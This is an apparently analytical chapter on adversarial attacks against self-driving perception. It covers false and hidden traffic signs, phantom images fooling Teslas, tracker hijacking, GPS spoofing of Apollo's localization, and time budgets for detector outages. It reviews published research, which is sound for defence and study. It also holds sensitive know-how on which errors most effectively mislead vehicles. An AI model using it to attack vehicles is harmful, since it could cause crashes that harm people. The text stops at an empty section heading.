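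## Why is it harder to hide a sign briefly than to make one appear?

Many production cars keep a traffic sign in memory after the camera loses sight of it, so once the camera has detected a real sign, later misses no longer matter. The same memory also keeps false signs, so a brief false detection can affect the car after its cause is gone. The stop-sign simulations described earlier did not include this memory, but researchers have since measured its effects on commercial cars.

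### A memory that lasts until the car passes the sign

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* calls this design spatial memorization. The system stores a detected sign's type and location and clears them only after the car passes that location, however long that takes. By contrast, a tracker usually drops a missing object within three seconds.

The researchers tested four 2023 and 2024 model-year cars. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the spot where the sign had been and watched the car's display. A speed limit counted as remembered if it appeared on the display as the car passed the spot. A stop sign counted as remembered if its symbol stayed on the display until then.

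Three of the four cars retained the sign in every trial, even after a one-second view and a 60-second wait. The fourth, C1, had lost it in every trial, even after a three-second view and the shortest wait. Each combination of viewing time and wait had three trials.

A new speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so the cars displayed it only when they were halfway past the sign. By then the sign is out of the front camera's view, so the system has to rely on what it stored earlier.

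### Every chance against any chance

Suppose that the approach to a sign consists of *m* stretches of road, each long enough for the system to detect a sign and store it. To hide a real sign, a patch has to prevent detection in every stretch. A false sign needs to succeed in only one. If *f*ᵢ is the chance of success in stretch *i* and the stretches are independent, then

chance of hiding = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

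chance of appearing = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₘ)

With five stretches at 50% each, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance of a false sign appearing in at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

| Chance of success in each of five stretches | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

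The 2025 study defines two metrics in this way, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing. Both adjust for the fact that researchers usually measure success in distance bands that don't match the stretches. If a car at speed *v* needs *t* seconds to store a sign, an approach of *d* metres contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) stretches. With *n* measured bands, the metrics raise each band's success rate (for SysAA, its failure rate) to the power *m*/*n*. When *n* and *m* are both five, the exponent is one and the metrics give the same 3.1% and 96.9%.

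The difference between these figures, 93.8 percentage points, is the maximum for five stretches, although the study describes the gap as 93.8 points or more. The gap shrinks towards zero as the success rate in each stretch approaches 0 or 100%.

The chance of hiding a sign depends heavily on *t*. In the study's data, the RP2 patch hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 56.8% of frames on average between 0 and 30 m, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 m. For a car at 35 mph, the formula gives a 20% chance of hiding the sign if the system needs a full second to store it, 4% if it needs half a second, and 0.2% if it needs a quarter of a second. The study's average chance over three speeds and twenty values of *t* up to one second is 6.6%.

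The choice of metric can also reverse which attack appears more effective. The SIB hiding patch succeeded in 87% of frames on the detector it was designed for, about three times the rate of a SIB pattern that imitates a sign. When the metric accounted for memory, the hiding patch scored 45% and the false sign 88%. On six other detectors, the hiding patch averaged 12% and the false sign 64%.

These calculations assume that the stretches are independent, which is as doubtful for a sticker as it was for single frames. If a pattern works either for the whole approach or not at all, and each happens half the time, hiding a sign and making one appear both succeed 50% of the time. Given equal success rates in each stretch, hiding can never be more likely to succeed than appearing, because a pattern that works in every stretch also works in at least one. But the gap between them can be anything from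 zero to the values in the table.

The formulas use the share of frames as the chance of success in a whole stretch, so they also leave out the tracker's hit count. The next table instead counts frames over a 52-frame approach, as at 35 mph and 20 frames a second. It assumes that the detector finds the sign, real or false, in a random half of the frames, and that the system stores the sign permanently after *H* detections in a row.

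| Consecutive detections needed (*H*) | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 43% | 57% |
| 6 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

So under a strict confirmation rule, errors that flicker hide a real sign more easily than they create a false one. One unbroken error still does the opposite, because ten wrong frames in a row are enough to store a false sign under any of these rules, while the other 42 frames leave plenty of time to detect a real one.

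### Hiding signs from four commercial cars

The researchers also tested whether published patches could hide signs from the same four cars. They reproduced RP2, SIB and FTE, and made a version of each patch with each of two detectors, because they had no access to the cars' own software. C1 and a second car, C2, recognised stop signs. C2 and the other two cars recognised speed limits. Testing six patches on each of these five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations.

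The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph and with three runs per combination. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the patch never hid the sign. In the other two, one with RP2 and one with SIB, the patch hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on detectors other than the one used to make the patch.

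The study suggests spatial memorization as a potential major cause of the low rate, but the results for individual cars give this only limited support. C2, the only car that any patch fooled, had spatial memorization. C1 did not have it, and none of the six patches fooled that car, so memorization can't explain its resistance.

The scoring makes the comparison less clear. A stop-sign attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it. Even a short display on C1 may have been enough, which would have helped C1 much as remembering the sign would.

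The low speed also made the signs harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If the system needs one second to store a sign, and a patch has an independent 97% chance of working in each of the 22 one-second stretches, the patch hides the sign for the whole approach in only about half of the runs. The two successful patches must therefore have hidden the sign almost completely, yet the same patches failed completely on C1. This suggests that the outcome depended largely on whether a patch worked on a particular car's detector at all.

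The study notes that SysHA gives a similarly low figure, 12.6%, for the same types of patch on the six other detectors. But that figure assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph. At 5 mph, with the average success rates and a full second to store a sign, the formula gives a chance of about 2 in a million. The agreement with the road tests is therefore weak evidence that memory caused the failures.

Three runs are also too few to rule out chance, since a patch that worked 63% of the time would still fail all three in about one test in twenty. The researchers could not do many more runs because testing one car already took over two hours and the light would have changed. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

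### False signs on production cars

False signs succeeded much more often in a later test on two production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* used printed patterns that most people did not take for traffic signs. The patterns made one car display a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. Each car drove past ten times with the pattern ahead of it and ten times with the pattern to one side. The overall success rate was 97%. Between runs, the researchers had to move the car away and clear its memory, because a false sign stored in one run could otherwise have counted in the next.

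The contrast between 97% and 6.67% fits the all-versus-any argument, but it is not a controlled comparison because the two studies used different cars, signs and ways of making the patterns. The newer method's false signs also worked on many detectors, while the older hiding patches did not.

Displaying a sign is also easier than making a car stop for it. The researchers attribute the older false signs' failure to stop a simulated car mainly to their short range. On YOLO v3, the older SIB pattern worked only within about 15 m, while the new one worked from 30 m. One detection may be enough to store a sign, but it must come while the car still has time to act.

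### A stop sign shown for half a second

The best-known tests of brief false signs used ordinary pictures of signs and people instead of adversarial patterns. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) called these pictures phantoms in *Phantom of the ADAS*. They tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's driving computer, HW2.5 and HW3, and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but does not control the car.

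To measure the effect of display time, researchers placed a screen 2 m in front of a Tesla and projected a stop sign onto it for between 41 ms and one second. The car recognised every sign shown for longer than 416 ms, but was less reliable below that. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a 2020 WIRED article, a Mobileye device needed only an eighth of a second.

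These times indicate how much confirmation each system required. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"* (2021) reports that a car at 60 km/h travels about 2 m in 125 ms and nearly 7 m in 400 ms. At 20 frames a second, 416 ms is about eight frames, twice the four that Baidu Apollo's tracker requires. The Tesla's filter was therefore fairly strict, and it rejected many one-frame errors, but an error lasting half a second could get through.

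The researchers then tested whether the car would act on such a sign. In *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021), a Tesla on Autopilot drove along a campus road towards a 42-inch television playing an advertisement. A stop sign appeared in one corner of the picture for 500 ms, and the car stopped in the middle of the road.

The sign must have disappeared before the car finished braking, because even from 10 mph, a stop at 3.4 m/s² takes 1.3 seconds. The software kept responding to a sign that was no longer visible, as it would with spatial memorization. A rule that holds the brakes once the car has begun to stop would produce the same behavior, so the test can't show which mechanism was responsible.

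It was a single demonstration, and the manufacturers disputed its importance. The newsletter article *Phantom Menace* reports that Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's internal configuration to turn on an experimental stop-sign feature. Mobileye said its system "saw an image of a street sign, and this is good enough". That reply describes the problem fairly well, since a system designed to recognise a sign by its appearance has no basis for rejecting a good picture of one.

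The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could have detected a solid object where the camera detected a projected pedestrian. Paganini (2020), in an article also titled *Phantom of the ADAS*, reports that the car still slowed from 18 to 14 mph. The researchers believe that Tesla had chosen to be "better safe than sorry" and gave the camera priority over the other sensors. This is the right choice when only the camera detects a real pedestrian.

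### Checking whether a sign is real

Nassi and colleagues proposed checking each detected sign before the car acts on it. In their system, GhostBusters, one small neural network assesses whether the sign belongs in that place, a second examines its surface, a third detects unusual brightness, and a fourth estimates depth from the apparent motion between frames. A fifth network combines their results and classifies the sign as real or fake.

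On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real sign. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Adding GhostBusters to seven sign detectors reduced the success rate of phantoms from around 90% to below 1% on average. Each check took about 1.2 ms, which is short compared with the 50 ms between frames at 20 frames a second.

These results may not carry over to a bright digital billboard or a printed pattern, because all the phantoms were projections onto nine surfaces and the test images came from the same two collections as the training images. The test also produced no false alarms, but even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700.

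The system's memory of signs makes this check harder to get right. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* notes that a defence against false signs has to succeed every time the system could store one, while a single success during the approach is enough to defeat hiding. If GhostBusters had an independent 0.6% chance of missing a phantom in each frame, it would miss at least one frame in ten about 6% of the time. Requiring several accepted frames in a row would stop most of these isolated failures, but it would not help if the check failed on every frame of the same image.

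Requiring confirmation from another sensor also carries risk. Nassi told WIRED that a system that ignores everything its other sensors can't confirm "will probably have some accidents". In the same article, Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, argued that cars with lidar had already solved the problem, because lidar measures distance and is unaffected by the picture on a billboard. His argument is convincing for a pedestrian projected onto empty road but less so for a sign shown on a billboard, because lidar can confirm that a solid object is there but not whether it is a genuine traffic sign.

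### What is known about newer cars

OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes a later incident that supports that distinction. A man made Waymo's driverless cars stop by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. The cars have lidar, but the shirt was a real surface in a plausible place. The incident shows that a car with several sensors can accept a false sign, but not how briefly the sign could appear and still make a car stop, because this one stayed visible.

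Similar errors occur without any intent to deceive. Futurism describes a Tesla Model 3 that repeatedly braked on the same stretch of road because a billboard there showed a large stop sign.

More recent Teslas may be better at avoiding unnecessary braking. In 2026, the US road safety regulator closed an investigation into unexpected braking in nearly 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars (OECD, *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates*, 2026). Reports of the problem had dropped sharply after software updates, and the regulator had received no reports of crashes or injuries. But unexpected braking can have many causes, so the drop doesn't show that the cars reject false signs more often.

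Reactions can also differ between hardware generations. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) describes an informal test in which a 2025 Cybertruck and a 2022 Model Y reacted very differently to a wall printed with a photograph of a road. But the light was fading during the Cybertruck's run, which made the wall easier to see. None of these reports measured how long a false object has to be visible, so the 416 ms figure applies to the cars tested in 2020 and may be out of date for current ones.

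### What persistence does to each kind of error

An example shows how much the type of memory matters. A car is travelling at 35 mph. Its camera runs at 20 frames a second, and its tracker uses Apollo's settings (*H* = 4 and *R* = 6). An error affects ten frames in a row, or half a second.

| Error lasting half a second | Tracker alone | Tracker with spatial memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a sign that the car has already detected | Sign missing for 0.4 s | No effect |
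| Creates a false sign 30 m ahead | False sign lasts 0.6 s | False sign lasts until the car has passed that place, about 1.9 s at constant speed |

With the tracker alone, briefly hiding a sign and briefly making a false one appear have effects of similar length. Spatial memorization removes the effect of hiding a sign, but makes the effect of a false sign last about three times as long, or longer if the car brakes for it. The effect of a false speed limit could last even longer, because the limit starts to apply only when the car passes the sign.

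Memory can also preserve an error in a sign's position. If the system stores a stop sign 5 m too close, the car may stop 5 m early unless later detections correct the stored location. The tests on commercial cars did not cover whether such corrections occur. Memory also matters when the detector mistakes one speed limit for another. A system that keeps its first reading will act on an error made far from the sign, while one that keeps its latest reading will act on an error made close to it.

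A designer could remove false signs sooner by having the car delete a stored sign when the camera has a clear view of its location and detects no sign there. But a patch that hides a real sign at close range would produce the same observation, and the car would then delete a sign it had correctly detected from farther away.

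## When can a few wrong frames have lasting effects?

A track's estimated velocity, like a stored sign, can outlast the frames that created it. In the earlier Kalman filter example, correct measurements removed almost all of a false velocity within a second. But if correct measurements stop reaching the track, nothing removes the false velocity, and the mechanisms that protect the tracker against detector errors then carry it forward.

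### How a track loses its object

Suppose the detector reports the car ahead slightly to the left of its true position. The report is close enough to match the car's track, so the filter updates the track and estimates a leftward velocity. The detector then misses the car for a few frames, and the predicted track moves left. When the detector finds the car again, the track may be too far away to match it. The tracker then treats the car as a new object, which needs *H* detections before it gets a track. Meanwhile, the old track keeps drifting until the tracker deletes it after *R* frames without a match.

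Jia and colleagues called this effect tracker hijacking. With their recommended setting at 30 frames a second, the drifting track can last two seconds after the detector recovers, and the real car has no track of its own for 0.2 seconds. A parked car can seem to pull out into the lane and cause an emergency stop, or the car ahead can seem to leave the lane while it is still there.

A designer can calculate how long a gap the tracker tolerates after one displaced detection. Let *δ* be the largest distance at which a detection still matches a track. In a settled α-β filter, a detection displaced by *δ* shifts the position estimate by *αδ*, and the false velocity adds *βδ* with each later frame. The real object stops matching once the total exceeds *δ*, which happens after

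*n* = (1 − *α*)/*β* frames.

The distance *δ* cancels out because a stricter matching limit reduces the largest possible displacement and the room for recovery by the same factor. The tolerance therefore depends only on the gains, as the table shows for the three trackers from the Kalman filter section.

| Assumed acceleration | *α* | *β* | Missed frames tolerated at 20 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|
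| 1 m/s² | 0.15 | 0.012 | about 70 (3.5 s) |
| 5.1 m/s² | 0.30 | 0.053 | 12 (0.6 s) |
| 20 m/s² | 0.51 | 0.176 | 1 (0.05 s) |

A tracker tuned to follow sudden manoeuvres can therefore lose an object after a very short gap.

A gate that widens as the filter's uncertainty grows does better than a fixed limit. In the middle tracker, a three-standard-deviation gate accepts a detection that is off by at most 0.72 m. If the detector then misses the object for five frames, the prediction is off by 0.45 m when the object reappears, but the gate has widened to about 1 m, so the object still matches. In the earlier example, however, the same widening eventually let a lasting false position into the track. The calculation covers a single displaced detection of a steadily moving object, and several displaced detections in a row could build up a larger false velocity.

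### Twenty driving clips

Jia and colleagues tested the effect on 20 video clips, hand-picked from 100 random clips in Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of recorded drives. In ten clips they tried to make a parked vehicle's track move into the lane, and in the other ten they tried to make the track of a vehicle ahead move off the road. The pipeline consisted of the YOLO v3 detector and a Kalman-filter tracker that matched boxes by overlap.

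On average, two to three consecutive wrong frames were enough to have a lasting effect. With three frames, the success rate was close to 100%, compared with at most about 25% for hiding the vehicle. The result was similar for reserved ages of *R* = 60 and *R* = 5. Once the track has a false velocity, a long reserved age gives no protection and makes the drifting track last longer.

A single wrong frame was enough in 50% of the 20 clips at one setting of the filter's assumed measurement noise and in 30% at another. That is a difference of four clips, too few to show which setting is safer. Fewer wrong frames were generally enough when the vehicle was parked than when it was moving. Jia and colleagues explain that a parked vehicle already moves away from the lane in the camera's view, so a false velocity towards the lane differs more from its true motion.

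Jia and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the vehicle's detections no longer matched any existing track when the wrong frames ended. The trials used recorded video, so no planner reacted to the tracks and no vehicle braked or steered. The near-100% figure is also weak evidence of how easily a patch could produce the displaced detection, because the evaluation specified the false box positions by hand, according to *ControlLoc*, the 2025 study quoted earlier for the 98% claim. When the *ControlLoc* team reproduced the patch method from the appendix of Jia and colleagues' paper, it succeeded about 21% of the time on digital video and never in physical tests. The clips therefore show how a tracker responds to a particular short sequence of errors, but not how often that sequence would occur.

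*Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tracker cannot correct for a detector that keeps making errors. The study altered whole images for 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps in the CARLA simulator and tested four trackers that use Kalman-type prediction. With YOLO v3 as the detector, a standard score that combines detection and tracking accuracy fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. The trackers were largely unaffected in the first frames, when false detections were still rare. In a second test, which added one fixed pattern to every frame, the false boxes mostly had classes such as "bird" or "chair", which a driving system would often discard. The study did not measure the effect on driving.

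### Does the error reach the warning light?

In their 2020 study of collision warnings, Ma and colleagues object that momentary manipulations like those Jia and colleagues studied do not reliably mislead the logic that uses the tracker's output. They simulated the camera-and-radar warning system described earlier, running it at 20 frames a second. They falsified only the camera's measurements, and the simulated driver reacted after 1.2 seconds.

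In one scenario, a car at 27 m/s approached another at 17 m/s. With a normal warning, the driver braked when the gap was 14.6 m and needed 12.8 m to avoid a collision, which left a margin of 1.8 m. Ma and colleagues tried to suppress the first ten red warnings, which would delay braking by half a second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that delay uses up 5 m, so the driver would brake too late. A delay of four frames would have used up the margin.

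In the other scenario, the car ahead was pulling away and a third vehicle followed 7 m behind. The aim was to produce a false red warning for two seconds, so that the driver would brake and the distracted driver behind would hit the car.

The table compares runs in which false measurements began only with the target period to runs in which they began 1.25 seconds earlier.

| Scenario | Target period | Wrong lights missed, no earlier errors | Wrong lights missed, errors from 1.25 s earlier |
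|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed warning | 10 frames | 1 | 0 |
| False warning | 40 frames | 3 | 1 |

In the false-warning scenario, this difference decided the outcome. The collision still happened if up to two frames at the start showed the correct light, so it depended on the earlier errors. The other scenario is less clear. Ma and colleagues treat the one missed light as a failure, but in their driver model the driver brakes only after a red light has lasted 1.2 seconds. One isolated red frame would not have made the driver brake, so the crash might have happened anyway.

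The successful errors lasted 1.75 and 3.25 seconds in total, and the unsuccessful ones also continued throughout the target period. In the simulation, the filter delayed the effect of false measurements by a few frames, and errors that started earlier could overcome this delay. The simulation did not compare long errors with errors of one to three frames.

The analysis by Ma and colleagues also left out the mechanism behind tracker hijacking. It assumed a single object whose measurements always reach its track, so a brief false velocity fades quickly. A hijacked track stops receiving correct measurements, so the false velocity does not fade. Their objection is still reasonable for a system that matches the object to its track again. A false track must also last long enough for the later logic to act on it.

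The size of the false measurements also mattered. Ma and colleagues limited how far each camera reading could differ from its true value, in metres for distance and metres per second for velocity. With a limit of 18, all ten suppressed warnings turned green. With 16, four did, and with 14, none. Since the radar readings were correct, even a loose check for disagreement between the camera and radar would have made the attack harder. But the study counted only green lights here, and the driver model treats yellow the same way as green, so some warnings may still have been yellow instead of red at the limit of 14.

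### The Apollo tracker and a limit on large deviations

In *A Certifiable Security Patch for Object Tracking in Self-Driving Systems*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested whether a false track can change driving in a more complete system. They ran Baidu Apollo in the SVL simulator with another car driving straight beside it. After a displaced detection and a few missed ones, Apollo braked hard because it predicted that the other car was moving sideways into its path.

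The false detections came from the lidar side of the system. Apollo combined camera and lidar but used only lidar matches to decide whether to keep a track, so a frame with no lidar match counted as a miss even if a camera detection matched the track. The experiment therefore confirms that planning can act on a hijacked track. It does not show that a printed or projected pattern could cause one in this version of Apollo, because a correct lidar detection would have kept the track matched.

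Pan and colleagues blame the Kalman filter, which they say gives more weight to a measurement when it lies farther from the prediction. The equations in their appendix do not support this, because the gain does not depend on that distance. The filter's weakness, as described earlier, is that nothing limits how far a single measurement can shift the estimate.

Their proposed fix adds the missing limit. The tracker records how far recent measurements were from its predictions along each axis and removes outliers from the record. If a new deviation exceeds the 95th percentile of a distribution fitted to the record, the filter reduces it to that value and keeps its direction, whereas a gate would discard the measurement. In the α-β example, the cap would be about 0.47 m. A measurement 2 m off would then shift the estimated position by 0.14 m instead of 0.6 m and add 0.5 m/s of false velocity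 instead of 2.1 m/s.

Pan and colleagues tested the cap on 21 recorded drives from the KITTI dataset. The table gives the largest false deviation of a track, in metres for trackers that use road coordinates and in pixels for those that use image coordinates.

| Tracker | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, lidar | 4.53 m | 0.30 m |
| AB3DMOT, a research tracker using lidar | 1.71 m | 0.58 m |
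| Apollo, camera | 126 pixels | 91 pixels |
| Tracker of Jia and colleagues, camera | 413 pixels | 196 pixels |

For both lidar trackers, the remaining deviation was below the 0.9 m that would put the object off a local road. The camera trackers, the ones a visual pattern would affect, improved much less. The average deviation for Jia and colleagues' tracker fell only from 31 to 26 pixels.

The cap also did little to keep tracks matched to their objects. Pan and colleagues counted how many additional frames each track went unmatched. With the cap, the average fell from 49 to 48 for AB3DMOT and rose from 238 to 248 for the tracker of Jia and colleagues, so reducing the false velocities evidently did not help these trackers match the objects again. Tracks in Apollo's lidar tracker went unmatched for only 0.1 additional frames on average even without the cap, and never for more than two. Its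 errors could be large, but it seems to have matched its objects again almost immediately.

The results were sensitive to the choice of percentile. When Pan and colleagues raised the cap from the 95th to the 99th percentile, the largest deviation in AB3DMOT rose from 0.58 to 1.27 m. At the 90th percentile, its score for normal tracking accuracy dropped from 0.85 to 0.55, while at the 95th the loss was small. They did not test the cap in a complete driving system, where a real swerve could also exceed it.

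### From a screen on a car to simulated collisions

*ControlLoc* provides the strongest physical evidence for tracker hijacking. The attack must make the detector first report the vehicle in the wrong place and then miss it, so the pattern has to change between frames. Because a printed sticker cannot change, the researchers used a 32-inch screen on the back of a car, which showed an ordinary advertisement with a few altered frames. This threat should therefore be grouped with momentary displays.

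On recorded drives, the method succeeded in 98.1% of cases across four detectors and four trackers, and needed 2.8 frames on average. Success again meant that the vehicle no longer matched any existing track. Apollo's tracker was slightly more resistant than the others, with a success rate of 96.9% and an average of 3.2 frames. The researchers also found that 87% of the 15 leading trackers with published code on a common benchmark used the same two counters, so the weakness is not specific to one product.

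The physical tests used footage of the screen filmed from an approaching car in 72 combinations of light, background and lateral position, with five clips of each. Apollo's detector and tracker then processed the footage. The average success rate was 79%, with 87% on a cloudy day, 77% in sunshine and 73% at night. The screen looked dim in sunlight and caused glare at night.

These tests also went no further than the tracker. To study the effect on driving, the researchers measured how far and how fast the tracks had moved, then injected the same displacements into Apollo in the SVL simulator. They ran each scenario ten times at each of several speeds. No collisions or unnecessary stops occurred without the injected errors. With them, collisions occurred in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3% according to the paper's abstract, but in 72.1% and 82.9% according to its detailed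 results. The rate of unnecessary stops is therefore uncertain by more than 13 percentage points.

If every simulated run started from a track that had already moved, the overall risk is lower than the rate for either stage. A 79% chance of moving the track and a 77.5% chance of a driving effect (the average in the detailed results) would give an overall risk of about 61%. This is a rough estimate, because both rates may depend on the same conditions.

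Speed had opposite effects in the two scenarios. When the vehicle ahead seemed to leave the lane, collisions were less common at low speed, because the false track could expire before the car reached the vehicle. When a parked vehicle seemed to move into the lane, unnecessary stops were less common at high speed, because the car could pass before the false track had moved far enough to trigger braking. How long a hijacked track must last and how far it must move therefore depend on the car's situation. This supports part of the 2020 objection by Ma and colleagues, but the simulated Apollo still often acted on the false track.

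When Apollo combined camera and lidar data, the errors remained effective in 76.8% of cases if the camera was the main sensor, but lidar often corrected them if it was the main sensor. *ControlLoc* did not test a commercial driving system, and it notes that such systems have resisted many earlier attacks.

The researchers also tested PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether an object's motion fits its class. The false tracks passed this check in 98.8% of cases, because drifting into the next lane is plausible motion for a car. They suggest treating tracks without a matching detection more strictly, for example by reducing confidence in a track the longer it goes without one. This would remove false tracks sooner, but also correct tracks whose objects the detector has missed.

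### When the filter's own uncertainty is high

Missed measurements raise a filter's gain and widen its gate, so a wrong measurement can shift the estimate most when the filter has recently lacked good ones. In the α-β example, six missed frames raise the position gain from 0.3 to 0.72 and widen the gate from 0.72 m to about 1.1 m. The largest shift one wrong measurement can cause in the position estimate therefore grows from 0.22 m to about 0.8 m.

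*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) found the same weakness in Apollo's localization software, which estimates the car's own position from GPS, lidar matched against a detailed map, and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. A Kalman filter merges the three and rejects measurements that fail an outlier test. The study used false GPS signals, not patches or cameras, but it examines the filter more thoroughly than the tracking studies do.

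The researchers searched for the worst possible sequence of ten false GPS positions, one per second. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, even the worst sequence moved the position estimate by less than 8 cm. The outlier test kept the first shift to 6 cm or less, and five lidar positions then pulled the estimate back before the next false one arrived. In a recording of a real drive, combining sensors still kept the error under 50 cm in 71% of the ten-second windows.

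In 14% of the windows, however, the error grew roughly exponentially and exceeded 2 m. As the estimate moved away from the true position, the correct lidar positions began to fail the outlier test, so the filter rejected the only measurements that could have corrected the estimate. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

The odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter's uncertainty was large at the start of the window, and 12 times as high when the lidar matching reported large uncertainty. The correlations were moderate, at 0.42 and 0.44, so high uncertainty did not guarantee a take-over. The size of the disagreement between lidar and filter was a weaker predictor.

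When the false signals could continue for two minutes, Shen and colleagues could move the estimate far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and successful attempts took less than 35 seconds on average. These errors were not brief, but the study is relevant to short errors because it shows that a filter's resistance varies with conditions. A designer who tests a filter only with clear lidar data and a settled estimate will measure its resistance at its strongest.

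### Estimates that add up motion

Some estimates keep an error even when every later measurement is correct. Visual odometry is an example. It compares successive camera images to work out how far the car has moved between them, and adds these steps together to get the distance travelled. If *eᵢ* is the error in step *i*, the position error after *k* steps is

*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *eₖ*.

Each later step measures only new motion, so it contains no information about an earlier mistake. A tracker can correct its estimate because it measures the object's position again in every frame.

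The next table compares three cases for a car at 35 mph. The tracker is the one from the Kalman filter example, after a single measurement that was off by 2 m.

| Estimate and one-frame error | Position error at once | After 1 s | After 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked object, followed by correct measurements | 0.60 m | 0.02 m | practically zero |
| Odometry, one step wrong by 0.6 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
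| Odometry, heading wrong by 1° | 0 m | 0.27 m | 2.7 m |

The heading error is the worst of the three over time, because the software adds every later step in a slightly wrong direction. Errors from an inertial unit also grow, because the software adds up acceleration to get speed and speed to get position. An acceleration reading that is wrong by 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second leaves a speed error of 0.1 m/s, which becomes a position error of 1 m after ten seconds.

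Whether the errors cancel matters even more here than in a tracker. If the errors are random and independent, at about 1 cm per frame, they typically add up to about 35 cm after a minute of driving at 20 frames a second. If they are all 1 cm in the same direction, they add up to 12 m.

These errors can also affect an object that the camera has detected and located correctly. A car that has stored a stop sign's location must track its own movement to know when it will reach the sign. If it relies on odometry alone, a 0.6 m error in one step moves the expected stopping point by the same distance.

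Driving systems limit the accumulation of error with absolute position measurements, such as GPS or lidar matched to a map. Apollo's localization tracks motion between these measurements with an inertial unit, then uses GPS and lidar to correct the position. If each correction removes 30% of the remaining error and five arrive per second, about 17% of the error is left after one second.

Correct measurements can undo an error only if the filter accepts them. After a large odometry error, a correct absolute position looks like an outlier, and the filter may reject it for a while. If no other position measurements arrive, the filter's uncertainty grows, and its gate (the range of measurements it accepts) widens until the correct position falls inside. In a take-over, the filter keeps accepting false positions, which keep its uncertainty low, so the gate may never widen enough for it to accept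 the correct ones.

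## How long an error can a vehicle tolerate?

A designer can work out a time budget for an outage, meaning a run of frames in which the detector misses a real object. The budget depends on how long the tracker keeps the object without detections, how long it takes to report the object again, and how much time is left before the car must brake.

### A budget for one stop sign at 35 mph

The car from the earlier examples travels at 35 mph (15.6 m/s), processes 20 frames a second and uses Apollo's tracker settings (*H* = 4 and *R* = 6). It has no long-term memory for signs. It brakes at 6 m/s², so it must start braking 20 m before the stop line.

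The tracker keeps the sign through five missed frames, or 0.25 seconds, and deletes it at the sixth. Once detections resume, it needs four frames, or 0.2 seconds, to create a new track. An outage that deletes the track is therefore harmless only if it ends at least 0.2 seconds before the car reaches the 20 m point. If it begins *x* metres from the line, it can last at most

(*x* − 20)/15.6 − 0.2 seconds.

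A shorter outage of up to 0.25 seconds is harmless anywhere, provided that the tracker already had the sign.

| Distance from the line when the outage begins | Time left before the car must brake | Longest harmless outage, sign not yet tracked | Longest harmless outage, sign already tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 1.6 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 35 m | 1.0 s | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| 30 m | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
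| 25 m | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 0.25 s |
| 23 m | 0.2 s | none | 0.25 s |
| 20 m | none | none | 0.25 s |

A car that has not yet tracked the sign can tolerate no detector outage from about 3 m before the braking point. If it is already tracking the sign, it can tolerate at most five missed frames in a row, because the tracker drops the sign after that. If the detector misses a sixth frame just as braking begins, and the planner releases the brakes until the tracker starts a new track, the car stops about 3 m past the line.

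*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives a formula for how many distance estimates a perception system is guaranteed to produce while a car crosses the buffer before its braking point. If the car travels at speed *v*, the buffer is *r* metres long and the system runs *f* times a second, the number is *rf*/*v*, rounded down. A 10 m buffer gives the example car 12 estimates, but a 3 m buffer gives it only three, one fewer than the tracker needs.

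Braking affects how long an error the car can tolerate more than the tracker settings do. *Perception Simplex* (2022), a study of collision avoidance when obstacle detection fails, uses braking at 7.5 m/s² with no delay as the physical limit. At 35 mph, this moves the braking point to 16 m and lengthens the tolerable outages in the first column of results by about a quarter of a second. The gentle braking from the stop-sign study moves the braking point to 36 m and shortens those outages by a full second.

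### A published budget for a stopped car

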